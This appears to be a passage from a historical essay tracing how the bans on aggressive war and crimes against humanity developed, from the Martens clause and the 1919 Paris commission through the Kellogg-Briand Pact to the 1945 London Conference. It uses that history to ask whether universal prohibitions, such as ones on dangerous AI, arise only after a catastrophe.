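# Nuremberg, the UN Charter's ban on force, and whether core international prohibitions need a catastrophe first

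## What do these prohibitions forbid, and what was lawful before them?

A few prohibitions in international law bind every state, and no state may contract out of them. The best known date from the end of the Second World War. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which fifty states signed at San Francisco in June 1945, obliges members to refrain from the threat or use of force against other states. The Nuremberg Charter, which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union agreed that August, made aggressive war and crimes against humanity punishable, and in 1946 an international tribunal convicted German leaders of both. Many people conclude from this sequence that the world agrees on short, universal prohibitions only after a catastrophe. If they are right, the world is unlikely to agree on a few universal prohibitions on dangerous AI before something goes badly wrong.

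### How states make law

Because there is no world parliament, states make law for one another mainly by treaty and by custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it, usually by signing it and then ratifying it at home. For example, the convention on land warfare that governments adopted at The Hague in 1899 and revised in 1907 applied only in a war between parties to it. On paper, its rules stopped binding anyone in the war if even one small state outside the convention joined the fighting.

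Customary law has no such gap, but it is harder to identify. The International Law Commission, the expert body that the UN General Assembly charges with codifying international law, set out the method in the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). A customary rule exists only if states generally act in a certain way and accept that the law obliges or entitles them to do so. Habit alone is not enough, and neither is a belief that something ought to be law. In the Asylum case of 1950, the International Court of Justice found the practice of Latin American states on sheltering fugitives in embassies too inconsistent to support the rule that Colombia claimed. A customary rule binds even states that never signed anything, except a "persistent objector", a state that openly opposed the rule while it was forming and kept doing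 so.

Customary prohibitions are hard to prove from what states do. A state that obeys a ban on attacking its neighbours does nothing, and its inaction doesn't show whether the government thinks an attack unlawful, expensive or pointless. The Commission acknowledges in its commentaries that such cases tend to depend on whether states accept the inaction as law. It also suggests that conduct is better evidence that a state feels bound when it burdens the state or goes against its plain interests.

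Treaty rules can also become customary law. The Nuremberg judges held that by 1939 the Hague rules on land warfare had become binding on all states, so it no longer mattered which belligerents had ratified them.

### A duty on a state and a crime by a person

Most international law places duties on states. A state that breaks one must stop and make reparation, and other states may press it to do so, but nobody goes to prison for the breach. An international crime is an act for which an individual can be tried in court.

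Before 1914 the standard example of an international crime was piracy. The 1912 edition of Lassa Oppenheim's textbook *International Law. A Treatise* treats it as an "international crime" that any seafaring state could punish. A pirate who attacked a ship on the open sea lost the protection of his own country, and any nation's vessels could seize him and take him back to their own country for trial, where he could be sentenced to death. But states had a right, not a duty, to punish pirates, and German courts, for example, could not try foreigners who had attacked foreign ships.

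A country could not make an act an international crime by making it a crime under its own law. English law treated English subjects who carried slaves on the high seas as pirates, but international law did not. When British warships harassed American vessels suspected of slaving in 1858, the United States objected, rightly in Oppenheim's view.

Piracy was also, by definition, private violence. No rule like the one for pirates let a foreign court try a minister for ordering an invasion on his government's behalf. The tribunals of the 1940s extended personal liability to people who had acted for a state.

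### What the prohibitions cover

Article 2(4) binds states, and the Charter sets no penalties for individuals. It forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, whether or not anybody has declared war. The Charter leaves two main exceptions. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself or help defend another if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. The Council may also order military action, which today takes nine of its fifteen votes and the agreement of all five permanent members. Article 2(4) applies to members "in their international relations", so it does not cover a government's violence against its own population.

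The crime that corresponds to the ban on force is aggression, which means planning, starting or waging an unlawful war. The Nuremberg Charter called it "crimes against peace". It is a crime of leaders, so a conscript in an invading army does not commit it, though he may commit war crimes. Not every breach of Article 2(4) amounts to aggression, since a brief border skirmish can be unlawful without making anybody a criminal. The UN Charter uses the word "aggression" but does not define it, and leaves the Security Council to recognise it case by case.

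Crimes against humanity are murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation, persecution and similar acts committed against civilians on a large scale. Unlike war crimes, they may be committed against the state's own people. The prosecutor need not prove an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, which genocide requires. At Nuremberg the prosecution had to connect them with aggressive war or war crimes, a requirement known as the war nexus, but courts can now also punish those committed in peacetime.

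Peremptory norms, or jus cogens, rank above ordinary treaties and custom. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) sets out a two-part test. The rule must already be part of general international law, and the international community of states as a whole must accept that no derogation from it is permitted and that only a later rule of the same rank can change it. Acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states is enough.

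If two governments signed a treaty to invade a third country and divide it, the whole treaty would be void from the start, including its harmless clauses. A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm by persistently objecting to it, or plead necessity or any other excuse for a breach. Any state, not only the victim, may hold the offender responsible. The Commission's conclusions are non-binding guidance, and its list of peremptory norms records those it had already recognised as having that status. The list includes the prohibitions of aggression, crimes against humanity, slavery and torture, among others. It covers "aggression" rather than every use of force, and lawyers still disagree about whether the whole of Article 2(4) is peremptory.

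### What a state could lawfully do before 1914

Before the First World War a state that wanted something from another could go to war for it. Writers on international law argued about which causes were just, but their answers had little legal effect, because the same rules applied to both sides whatever the cause. Some held that war was a legal remedy for wrongs that no court could redress. Practice fitted that theory badly, because a state could enlarge its aims once fighting had started and had no duty to stop when its opponent offered to concede the original demand.

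The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call this system the Old World Order in their book *The Internationalists* (2017). The historian Nicholas Mulder, who reviews the book in Humanity's *The Rise and Fall of Euro-American Inter-State War*, sets out the four rules they find in it:

- Conquest was legal, so the winner acquired good title to the land it took.
- Gunboat diplomacy was normal, and a treaty signed under the threat of bombardment was still a treaty.
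- States outside a war could not impose economic sanctions on one side, because that broke the impartiality that neutrality demanded.
- Soldiers in a war could kill without answering for it personally.

The old rule on neutrality is perhaps the strangest to a modern reader. In 1900, a government that cut off trade with an invader while supplying the victim was breaking the law. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a state must now refuse to recognise gains from a serious act of aggression and must not help to maintain them.

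By 1914 states had agreed on many rules about how to fight. The Geneva Convention of 1864 protected wounded soldiers, a declaration of 1868 banned small explosive bullets, and the Hague conventions covered much of the rest, including how hostilities should begin. Armies could and did try their own soldiers and captured enemies for breaking the laws of war. But killing that those laws permitted was not a crime, even in an indefensible war, and for ordinary soldiers it still isn't. The law placed almost no limits on the decision to go to war.

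Mulder's larger objection is that the Old World Order, which he accepts is meant as an ideal type, describes only one kind of war, fought between formally equal states in Europe and America. He argues that international law in that period gave European states symmetrical rules among themselves and a means of building hierarchy in the rest of the world. This affects what "lawful" means, because European governments often thought the peoples they colonised had no rights under international law. A colonial conquest might therefore not count as a "war" that needed a rule to permit it.

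Within its own borders, a state was even less constrained. International law gave foreigners some protection, since injuring them injured their governments, but a government's own subjects generally had no international standing against it. There were exceptions, such as the Treaty of Berlin of 1878, which tied recognition of new Balkan states to religious equality, and the occasional interventions by European powers in the Ottoman Empire on behalf of Christians there. But strong states imposed these exceptions on weaker ones, and they created no general rule that a victim in, say, Russia or the Congo could invoke. The idea that domestic affairs are a state's own business survived into 1945. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter bans force in paragraph 4, and paragraph 7 bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", with an exception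 for the Security Council's enforcement measures.

### Four senses of "became law"

Historians and lawyers give very different dates for the ban on aggressive war, and much of the disagreement comes from using "became law" in four different senses.

- A text exists. Governments have written the rule down, and perhaps signed it. That can be a long way from law. In 1874 delegates in Brussels agreed a code for land warfare that never took effect because governments did not ratify it, and twenty-five years later the Hague conference took it as its starting draft.
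- The rule binds. Enough states have ratified the treaty for it to enter into force, or the rule has become custom. It may bind some states before others, and for custom there is seldom a clear first day.
- Courts punish people under it. For aggression this happened in the trials after the Second World War, and no international court has convicted anyone of it since.
- States mostly obey it. This is a question about behaviour, and the hardest of the four to settle.

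Hathaway and Patrick (2025) discuss whether states obey the ban on force in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* They point out that no UN member has disappeared through conquest, and that states which do use force usually feel compelled to justify it, most often as self-defence. They also grant that nuclear weapons and trade explain part of the restraint, and that powerful states have had far more latitude than small ones. A hypocritical excuse is some evidence that a rule has influence, but weaker evidence than a cancelled invasion.

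Several dates for the prohibition can be right, depending on which of these senses is meant. The Kellogg-Briand Pact, a treaty in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, dates from 1928. The wider Charter rule dates from 1945, and the convictions at Nuremberg date from 1946. Someone judging by states' behaviour might choose the late 1940s, when large conquests became rare, or might say that the invasion of Ukraine leaves the question open.

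The senses need not come in that order either. Courts have punished crimes against humanity since the 1940s, but states have still not concluded a convention devoted to them like the 1948 Genocide Convention. When punishment comes before a clearly binding rule, defendants can argue, as defence lawyers did at Nuremberg, that nobody may be punished for an act that was not a crime at the time (nullum crimen sine lege).

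### Three versions of the catastrophe claim

"Catastrophe" here means mass harm that has already happened, and an event that only came close is a near miss. The claim that core prohibitions need a catastrophe first can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The strongest version of the claim is that states do not agree on short universal prohibitions without a catastrophe first. One clear case of a pre-emptive ban, agreed before the thing banned had done mass harm, would refute it. But every treaty follows some war or massacre, so the claim needs to be narrower to be testable. The catastrophe must involve the kind of harm the rule forbids and be recent enough for the negotiators to have had it in mind. Catastrophes that led to no ban do not refute the claim, because they show only that catastrophe is not sufficient.

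A weaker version is that catastrophe speeds up what was already coming. A movement, partial treaties and shifting opinion were already leading towards a ban, and the disaster brought it forward. Supporting evidence would include a trend before the catastrophe and similar prohibitions that took longer to arrive without one. This version is hard to refute because we cannot know how the century would have gone without the war. If a ban would have come five years later anyway, the catastrophe hardly mattered, but if it would have taken another two hundred, the claim is close to saying the catastrophe was necessary.

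In the remaining version, the catastrophe affects the content of the law by determining which of several drafts already in circulation is adopted. If this is right, the rival drafts should predate the event, and the adopted text should reflect that particular disaster, perhaps fitting it better than the next one. The war nexus at Nuremberg is the kind of feature to examine. A text that lawyers wrote from scratch after the event would count against this version.

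The same catastrophe can both speed up a prohibition and select among existing drafts. Each version of the claim can also be true for one sense of "became law" and false for another. For example, states might write and even ratify a prohibition in quiet times but punish nobody under it until after a disaster. What people should do beforehand depends on which version is right. If catastrophe is strictly necessary, campaigning for a binding ban in advance will fail, but if it selects among existing drafts, a good draft written early may be very useful.

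## How much of this law existed before the Second World War?

Most drafts of these prohibitions date from before 1939, as we would expect if the Second World War mainly decided which drafts became law. By then lawyers and diplomats had been arguing for forty years about a minimum standard of humanity that governments owed to people in their power, and for twenty about a ban on war. In 1919 a single commission at Paris had to deal with both questions. States got much further with the ban on war than with the standard of humanity.

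### The "laws of humanity", 1899 to 1915

At the Hague conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on how an occupying army should treat civilians who took up arms against it. The great military powers wanted to be free to punish them as criminals. Belgium and other small countries, which had reason to expect invasion, objected. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and international lawyer, got them past the dispute with a paragraph for the convention's preamble. Under it, civilians and soldiers would still be protected in cases the written rules did not cover, by international law based on the customs of civilised nations, "the laws of humanity" and the demands of public conscience.

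The Martens clause was part of a treaty that most of the major powers ratified. But nobody had listed the laws of humanity or attached a penalty to breaking them, and the treaty applied only to war between its parties. It gave no obvious protection to people whose own government was killing them.

Britain, France and Russia made that further claim during the First World War. In April 1915 the Ottoman authorities began arresting Armenian leaders in Constantinople, and massacres and deportations spread through the eastern provinces. On 24 May the three governments issued a joint warning, which the United States, still neutral, passed on. The text survives in the US State Department's *Report of Allied warning to the Ottoman government to stop the massacres* (1915), a telegram to the American embassy in Constantinople. The three governments named the towns where massacres had taken place and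 accused the Ottoman authorities of conniving at the killing and often helping with it. They said they would hold members of the Ottoman government personally responsible for "new crimes of Turkey against humanity and civilization".

The Armenians were Ottoman subjects, so three governments were claiming that foreigners could hold ministers personally responsible for what they did to their own population.

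The universal wording replaced Russia's proposed "crimes against Christianity and civilization", which Britain had resisted. Facing History's *France, Great Britain, and Russia Joint Declaration, 1915* attributes the change to Britain's wish not to present the massacres as simply a crime of Muslims against Christians. *Teaching History Differently*, in the online magazine Orient XXI, gives a more self-interested motive, that Britain and France feared offending the Muslim populations of their own empires. Both explanations could be true. The American historian George Washington Williams had already used the phrase "crimes against humanity" in 1890 about King Leopold's rule in the Congo.

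The declaration had little legal substance. It was a threat by three belligerents against an enemy. It did not define the crime or provide a court to try it, and none of the three offered to answer for the treatment of its own subjects. It also did not stop the killing, most of which came afterwards.

### What the 1919 commission was willing to charge

In January 1919 the Paris peace conference set up a fifteen-member commission to report on responsibility for the war and for the crimes committed during it. The five main Allied powers appointed two members each, and five smaller countries appointed one each. Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, chaired it. The commission's report of 29 March and the American and Japanese dissents are in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Violation of the Laws and Customs of War* (1919).

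The majority was confident about prosecuting atrocities. It listed thirty-two kinds of offence, from massacres and the deportation of civilians to the poisoning of wells. It concluded that any enemy national, including a head of state, who had committed offences against the laws and customs of war "or the laws of humanity" was liable to prosecution. It proposed a High Tribunal of twenty-two judges, with a separate body of five to select the cases. Its description of the law the tribunal would apply repeated the Martens formula almost word for word. The reference article *Commission on Responsibilities* adds that the commission also considered the killing of the Armenians, as a matter ancillary to its mandate, under the name "crimes against the laws of humanity".

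Lansing and his fellow American, James Brown Scott, rejected this. They argued that the laws and customs of war were a definite standard that a judge could find in books of authority and in the practice of nations, while the laws of humanity varied with the individual. They quoted the seventeenth-century jurist John Selden, who had joked that leaving justice to the Chancellor's conscience was like making the Chancellor's foot the standard measure of length. They also cited a rule that the US Supreme Court had applied to federal crimes in 1812, under which the legislature must first make an act a crime, fix the punishment and say which court may try it. The Americans knew of no international statute that did this even for ordinary war crimes. They proposed using each country's existing military courts, and joining them together when the victims came from several countries.

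The two Japanese delegates also entered reservations, but did not object to the laws of humanity. They doubted whether belligerents could form a court to try their former enemies after the war, and whether international law contained any criminal law to apply to them. They also opposed trying heads of state, and convicting leaders merely for failing to prevent crimes.

The American objection was partly a defence of sovereign immunity, since Lansing and Scott held that a head of state answers only to his own people. But they had a point about vagueness. The majority never said which acts broke the laws of humanity without also breaking the laws of war. That distinction would have mattered most for a government's own subjects, and none of the majority's thirty-two headings mentioned them.

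### Why starting the war was not a crime

The commission was much more cautious about the decision to go to war. Harry Rhea reconstructs the discussion from the minutes in *The First Attempt to Prosecute the Crime of Aggression*. The French delegation brought a twenty-five-page memorandum, dated five days before the commission first met, which called a war of aggression a crime in the eyes of the universal conscience. Rhea thinks the British also set out to prosecute Kaiser Wilhelm II for aggression, but the British memorandum he quotes suggests they were more hesitant. Its drafters warned that an inquiry into the origins of the war would cover many years and countries, that witnesses would disappear in the meantime, and that historians might be better suited to the job than judges. They thought the Kaiser would be easier to convict for how Germany had fought.

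Most of that passage went into the commission's final report almost unchanged. The commission added that before 1914, states could take their disputes to mediation or arbitration at The Hague but had no legal duty to do so. It concluded that a war of aggression was therefore not "an act directly contrary to positive law", and it advised against prosecuting anyone for starting the war.

This was an accurate account of the old law. *At the Crossroads of Law and Licence* (Anatoly Levshin, 2014) cites the field manual that the US Army approved in April 1914, which stated that the law of nations allowed "every sovereign Government to make war upon another sovereign State".

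Belgium was a harder case, because the treaty of 1839 guaranteed its neutrality and Prussia was one of the guarantors. The German chancellor had admitted to the Reichstag on 4 August 1914 that the invasion breached international law. The commission still found that it could bring no criminal charge against anyone for the invasion, since no rule made individuals criminally liable for such a breach. It recommended a formal condemnation, suggested that the conference might create a "special organ" to deal with those responsible for the war, and thought it desirable to provide penalties for such acts in future.

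Lansing and Scott agreed that nobody could be charged. They wrote that a nation engaging in a war of aggression commits a crime, but they hesitated over future penalties because aggression is hard to tell from defence.

### The Kaiser and the Armenians

The Allied leaders wanted the Kaiser tried anyway. Article 227 of the Treaty of Versailles arraigned him for "a supreme offence against international morality and the sanctity of treaties", wording that avoided any claim that he had broken a criminal law. Five judges, appointed by the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, were to be guided by "the highest motives of international policy" and to choose whatever punishment they thought right. For everyone else, the treaty allowed trials only for violations of the laws and customs of war, dropping the laws of humanity.

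Wilhelm had fled to the Netherlands in November 1918, and in January 1920 the Dutch government, which was not a party to the treaty, refused to hand him over. It added that it would be willing to join a future international court if a statute defined the crimes before anyone committed them. Wilhelm died in the Netherlands in 1941 without standing trial. Germany also refused to surrender the hundreds of other men the Allies named. Its supreme court at Leipzig tried about a dozen of them and gave light sentences to those it convicted.

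The peace treaty with the Ottoman Empire, signed at Sèvres in August 1920, went further than Versailles. Under Article 230, the Ottoman government agreed to hand over those responsible for massacres on its territory during the war, and the Allies kept the right to choose the court. No earlier peace treaty had provided for international trials of officials for killing their own country's subjects. Ottoman courts martial had already sentenced several wartime leaders to death in their absence, under Ottoman law.

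But the treaty never came into force. Turkish nationalists under Mustafa Kemal rejected it, defeated the Greek army in Anatolia and negotiated a new settlement at Lausanne in 1923. The new settlement contained nothing like Article 230, and the parties attached an amnesty for political and related offences committed between August 1914 and November 1922.

After Lausanne, no government seriously tried to revive the idea of prosecuting officials for crimes against their own people until the Second World War. Treaties protected some minorities, but only in particular places, mostly in the new and enlarged states of eastern Europe. In 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish employee who had lost his job in Upper Silesia, complained to the League of Nations about the new Nazi laws. A German-Polish convention of 1922 protected minorities in that region, so Germany had to suspend its anti-Jewish laws there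 until the convention expired in 1937. The same laws stayed in force elsewhere in Germany, where no such treaty applied.

### The League of Nations and the wars it still allowed

The ban on war made more progress between the world wars. In the Covenant of the League of Nations, the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, members promised to respect and preserve one another's territory and independence against external aggression. They also promised to take any dangerous dispute to arbitration, to a court or to the League Council. But the Covenant did more to delay war than to forbid it.

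Suppose two members quarrelled over a border. They had to submit the dispute and then wait until three months after the decision before going to war. If the Council, not counting the two parties, agreed unanimously on a recommendation, neither could make war on a party that complied with it. If the Council split, both could take whatever action they thought necessary for "right and justice", including war. War was also possible against a state that ignored an arbitration award, and the Council could make no recommendation if it found that the dispute fell within one party's domestic jurisdiction.

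The Covenant's main restrictions applied to "war", and a government could always say it was not at war. In 1923 Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu, called this a peaceful measure to obtain reparation, and left with the full 50 million lire it had demanded. The Covenant provided for sanctions against members that went to war in breach of it, but each government decided for itself whether a breach had occurred, and the United States never joined the League.

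In October 1924 the League's Assembly unanimously recommended a treaty to close these gaps, the Geneva Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes. Its preamble called aggressive war an international crime. The treaty would make arbitration compulsory, which supplied a simple test for aggression. A state that went to war after refusing to arbitrate or rejecting the result would be presumed the aggressor unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise.

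The Protocol would have taken effect only after a disarmament conference had agreed a plan. It never reached that stage, and only Czechoslovakia ratified it. Britain changed government that autumn, and in March 1925 the new Conservative cabinet rejected the Protocol. Ministers worried that the Royal Navy would have to do most of the enforcing, possibly by stopping American ships.

The League Assembly again called aggressive war a crime in a 1927 declaration, and the American republics did the same at Havana in 1928. Neither resolution provided for a court or a punishment, so governments risked little by supporting them.

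### The Kellogg-Briand Pact

The treaty that finally renounced war came from outside the League. In 1918 Salmon Levinson, a Chicago corporate lawyer who held no public office, argued in print that the trouble with war was that it was legal. States had laws about how to fight, he wrote, but they needed "laws against war". He wanted to abolish war as a legal institution, much as countries had abolished duelling. His movement became known as the outlawry of war. Many of its American supporters distrusted both the League and enforcement by armies, which looked to them like more war.

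Levinson found an ally in William Borah, a senator from Idaho and a leading opponent of the League. But James Shotwell, a historian who supported the League, created the diplomatic opening by suggesting to Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, that France and the United States renounce war with each other. Briand made the offer publicly in April 1927, on the tenth anniversary of America's entry into the First World War. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, suspected that France wanted a promise of American neutrality in any future French war, and in December he replied that every country should be invited to join. This was awkward for Briand, who had promised military help to Poland and other allies. The French agreed once it was clear that the treaty would not protect a state that broke it.

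The text has two short operative articles. In Article I the parties condemn going to war to settle international disputes and renounce it "as an instrument of national policy" in their relations with each other. In Article II they agree that the settlement of all disputes between them, whatever their nature or origin, "shall never be sought except by pacific means".

The Pact's text does not mention self-defence. Kellogg told the other governments in a diplomatic note of June 1928 that every state kept its natural right to defend itself, and that each state alone was competent to decide when it had to do so. Britain had already reserved its freedom of action in certain unnamed regions of special interest to it. The US Senate approved the Pact by 85 votes to 1. Before the vote, its foreign relations committee had recorded its understanding that the treaty neither limited self-defence, which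 the committee took to include the Monroe Doctrine, nor obliged the United States to act against a violator.

Fifteen states signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris on 27 August 1928, and it came into force in July 1929. By 1939 more than sixty states had joined, almost every independent country, including Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union. The Pact had no provision for withdrawal, and it bound states that stayed out of the League of Nations or later left it. By 1930 nearly all states had ratified a treaty that forbade going to war to enforce a claim, which had been lawful in 1914.

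But the treaty had large gaps. It did not define war, create a body to decide whether a breach had occurred, or mention individuals. The only consequence for a state that went to war was losing the treaty's benefits, under a clause in the preamble. In 1933 the Soviet Union and several of its neighbours did agree on a definition of aggression in a separate convention. The aggressor was whichever state first declared war, invaded, attacked, blockaded or supported armed bands on another's territory. Poland signed and Finland joined the following year, but the Soviet Union invaded both in 1939.

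### Manchuria, Ethiopia and Poland

On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers set off an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in Manchuria, and blamed Chinese soldiers. The Japanese army used the explosion to justify occupying the region. Japan never declared war. It called the fighting an "incident" and its own conduct self-defence, and under Kellogg's note it could claim the right to decide for itself whether that was so.

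Henry Stimson, who had succeeded Kellogg, had no support at home for force or economic sanctions. In January 1932 he told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about in breach of the Pact. This became known as the Stimson doctrine, and the League Assembly adopted the same principle in March. Since conquest had given good title under the old law, refusing to recognise it was a real legal change, and the nearest thing to a penalty that anyone had found in the Pact. Non-recognition did not help the Manchurians. Japan set up a puppet state, Manchukuo, and when the Assembly accepted a report against Japan in 1933, by 42 votes to 1, Japan announced that it would leave the League.

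Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Within days the League Council found that Italy had gone to war in disregard of the Covenant, and about fifty states joined in economic sanctions. The sanctions left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italian forces used mustard gas and took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League ended the sanctions in July. By the end of 1938 Britain and France had recognised the conquest, despite the principle of non-recognition that the Assembly had adopted six years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union did not recognise it.

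Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, also without a declaration of war. Hitler told the Reichstag that Polish soldiers had fired on German territory and that his troops were returning fire. SS men had staged a raid on a German radio station the night before to support the story. The Soviet Union attacked from the east on 17 September, claiming that the Polish state had ceased to exist and that Soviet troops were protecting the Ukrainians and Belarusians there. The League took no action over Poland, although it expelled the Soviet Union in December for invading Finland.

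The Carnegie Council's *Was the 1928 Paris Peace Pact really a failure?* (2018), a review of Hathaway and Shapiro's book, recalls that the American diplomat George Kennan called the Pact "childish, just childish". It plainly failed to prevent war in the 1930s. Whether it had later effects is a separate dispute. Still, Japan, Italy and Germany all presented themselves as defenders, and none claimed the simple right to make war that the American field manual had described in 1914. Their excuses suggest that this right had become hard to assert in public.

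### What was ready by 1939

Nearly every state had renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and a few had agreed on what counted as aggression. Assemblies had called aggressive war a crime several times, but no treaty in force made leaders personally punishable for it. The one official body to have considered the question, in 1919, had concluded that leaders could not be punished for it. The Nuremberg prosecutors later relied on the Pact to argue that they could. The Pact also left room for governments to use force without calling it war.

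Much less law existed on crimes against humanity. The term existed, and the Allies had claimed in 1915 that ministers could be personally responsible. The 1919 commission had designed an international court and argued that high rank was no defence. Article 230 of the Treaty of Sèvres never came into force. States had still not created an international criminal court. After the assassination of King Alexander of Yugoslavia, they drew up a convention in 1937 for a court limited to terrorism, but no government ratified it.

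The ban on war as an instrument of policy was already binding when the Second World War began, so it did not need that war. But it is a poor example of a prohibition that arose without a catastrophe, because it followed the First World War, in which Rhea puts the dead at around eight million combatants and seven million civilians. Levinson began his campaign before the fighting had ended, and every government that signed in 1928 had lived through the war or its consequences. The timing fits the claim that prohibitions need a catastrophe less well. In 1919, when the harm was most vivid, the victors agreed only on a Covenant that still permitted some wars. The general renunciation came almost ten years later, in a calmer Europe, after a private campaign and a French attempt to get a promise from Washington.

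## How did aggression and crimes against humanity become crimes in 1945?

In 1919 the victors' lawyers advised against trying anyone for starting a war, and the one peace treaty that provided for trying officials who had killed their own country's subjects never came into force. In the summer of 1945 four governments took about six weeks to write aggression and crimes against humanity into the charter of a new court. Most of the ideas predated the conference, but the delegates disagreed about whether they were applying existing law or making new law.

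### Wartime plans

In January 1942 nine governments of occupied countries, most of them in exile in London, made punishing war crimes one of their main war aims. In the Moscow Declaration of 30 October 1943, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin promised to send Germans who had taken part in atrocities back to the countries where they had committed them, to face trial there. This was "without prejudice to the case of major criminals", whose offences had no particular location and whom the Allied governments would punish by joint decision (*Draft of Agreement and Charter, Reported by Drafting Subcommittee, July 11, 1945*, a conference paper put online by the human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor). The declaration dealt with atrocities, not with starting the war, and it did not promise the leaders a trial.

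As late as April 1945, Churchill's government argued for executing the leading Nazis without trial, because the public might see long proceedings as staged. In 1944, Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, had proposed shooting them. His main opponent in Washington was Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who in 1932 had refused to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria. Britain agreed to a trial in May, after Hitler's suicide.

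Stimson's department already had a plan, drafted in September 1944 by one of its lawyers, Colonel Murray Bernays, to solve two problems. The laws of war did not cover what the Nazis had done to German Jews and other Germans before 1939, and no court could try hundreds of thousands of SS men one by one. Bernays proposed charging the leaders with a conspiracy to dominate other countries by criminal means, so that pre-war persecution would count as a step in the conspiracy. The court could also declare whole organisations criminal, so that later courts could convict people for belonging to them. William Chanler, another War Department lawyer, argued that the war was itself a crime because Germany had renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact. Stimson and two cabinet colleagues put a version of the plan to Roosevelt for the Yalta conference, and in May 1945 President Truman chose Robert Jackson,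 a Supreme Court justice, to lead the American prosecution.

Roger Clark's *Nuremberg and the Crime Against Peace* reports that from 1935 Soviet legal writers, especially the law professor Aron Trainin, tried to describe aggression as a crime for which individuals would be held responsible. They also wanted an international court for cases that national courts could not be trusted to try. Trainin's book *Hitlerite Responsibility under Criminal Law*, published in English in 1945, included a class of crimes against peace. Jackson read it carefully before negotiating with Trainin.

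Jackson also relied on Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor from eastern Galicia, most of whose family the Germans had murdered. In March 1941 Jackson, then attorney general, had told lawyers in Havana that the United States could arm Britain without breaking the law of neutrality, because Germany's war was illegal. Lauterpacht had supplied arguments for that speech. At the London talks Jackson told the other delegates that the new edition of Oppenheim's textbook on international law, which Lauterpacht had edited, endorsed the speech.

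### The French objection

The London Conference ran from 26 June to 8 August 1945. Jackson negotiated for the United States and Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, the attorney-general, for Britain. Judge Robert Falco and Professor André Gros represented France, and General Iona Nikitchenko, a senior Soviet judge, represented the Soviet Union with Trainin. *Report of Robert H. Jackson* (Jackson, 1949) contains the drafts and minutes. In the preface, Jackson recalls that the definition of the crimes caused the most serious disagreement, and that he would have let the conference fail rather than give way on it.

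On 19 July Gros told the others that France did not think launching a war of aggression was a crime by an individual. He said a state that launched one might commit an international crime, but the consequence was a duty to repair the damage. No rule set a punishment for the men who had decided on the war, he argued, and in declaring a punishment "you are actually inventing the sanction". He reminded Jackson that the 1919 commission had reached the same conclusion, and warned that the Germans would quote the American members' dissent against them.

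Gros proposed starting with acts that everyone agreed were crimes, such as murdering prisoners and deporting civilians, and following the chain of responsibility up to the men who had planned the invasions. The same people would be tried, and nobody could accuse the court of making up law. In his summary, the Americans wanted to win by proving that the war was illegal, while the occupied countries only wanted to show that the Nazis were bandits.

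Jackson refused, partly because the United States had justified its policy before Pearl Harbor by arguing that Germany's attack was unlawful from the start. While officially neutral, it had given Britain destroyers in exchange for bases and sent it supplies under the lend-lease programme. If launching the war had been lawful, that aid was hard to defend. Jackson said he was not in London to confess that his country had been wrong.

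Jackson was also franker about the law in private than the prosecution would later be in court. He told the delegates that all war-making had once been legal, that the Pact and later events had changed this, and that on personal responsibility international law was "indefinite and weak in our support". He therefore wanted the charter to declare the law, so that the judges could not find every allegation proven and then acquit the defendants because their acts were not crimes. Gros objected that this was *ex post facto* legislation, law made after the deed, by "four people who are just four individuals". Jackson replied that for the purposes of this trial they were a codification commission. Trainin agreed that four governments could declare certain acts criminal for the trial, and the French eventually accepted the charge.

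On a related point, Jackson failed to get aggression defined in the charter. He feared that without a definition the defendants would claim Germany had been fighting off encirclement, and the trial would turn into an argument over Allied policy before 1939. He proposed treating as the aggressor whichever state first declared war, invaded or attacked, a test that followed the convention the Soviet Union and its neighbours had signed in 1933. Maxwell Fyfe shared his worry because Britain had been planning its own operations in Norway shortly before the German invasion. Nikitchenko answered that defining aggression was a job for the United Nations, and Gros thought that once they began defining terms they would end up with 340 articles. Clark finds it surprising that the Soviet delegates rejected their own government's wording. The Soviet Union had an obvious reason to, having invaded Poland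 and Finland in 1939, though the minutes do not record anyone mentioning it. *Proposed Group Conference on International Criminal Law* (1946), a memorandum for an informal discussion group kept among the Tokyo war crimes trial papers, still put the definition of aggressive war first on its agenda in December 1946.

### A rule for the Axis or for everyone

The Soviet drafts made aggression a crime when "carried out by the European Axis". Nikitchenko saw no reason to legislate for the future. He said that the Allied leaders had already established at Moscow and Yalta that the Nazi leaders were criminals, and that the court only had to measure each man's guilt and fix a sentence. Jackson asked him, "why do we need a trial at all?"

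Jackson argued that a definition covering only the losing side could not be law. If certain acts were crimes, they were crimes "whether the United States does them or whether Germany does them". He repeated this on 31 July, according to notes in Equipo Nizkor's *Revised Definition of "Crimes", Submitted by American Delegation, July 30, 1945*, and refused to charge German officials with anything that would not be criminal if American officials did it. Trainin replied that other countries would be equally responsible for such acts, and that the Soviet wording only reflected this particular court's purpose.

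Under the compromise, the opening words of Article 6 gave the court power to try only people "acting in the interests of the European Axis countries", but the definitions of the crimes that followed had no such limit. Nikitchenko supplied the opening words on 2 August. John Barrett, a law professor quoted by the Robert H. Jackson Center, credits Jackson with a month of dogged argument for a universal rule. Levshin thinks the limit to the Axis still obscured that rule and made it unlikely that anyone would apply it to the victors. Both have a point, because the difference between the Soviet draft and the final text affected none of the defendants in 1945 but allowed later courts to reuse the definitions.

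### Where the names came from

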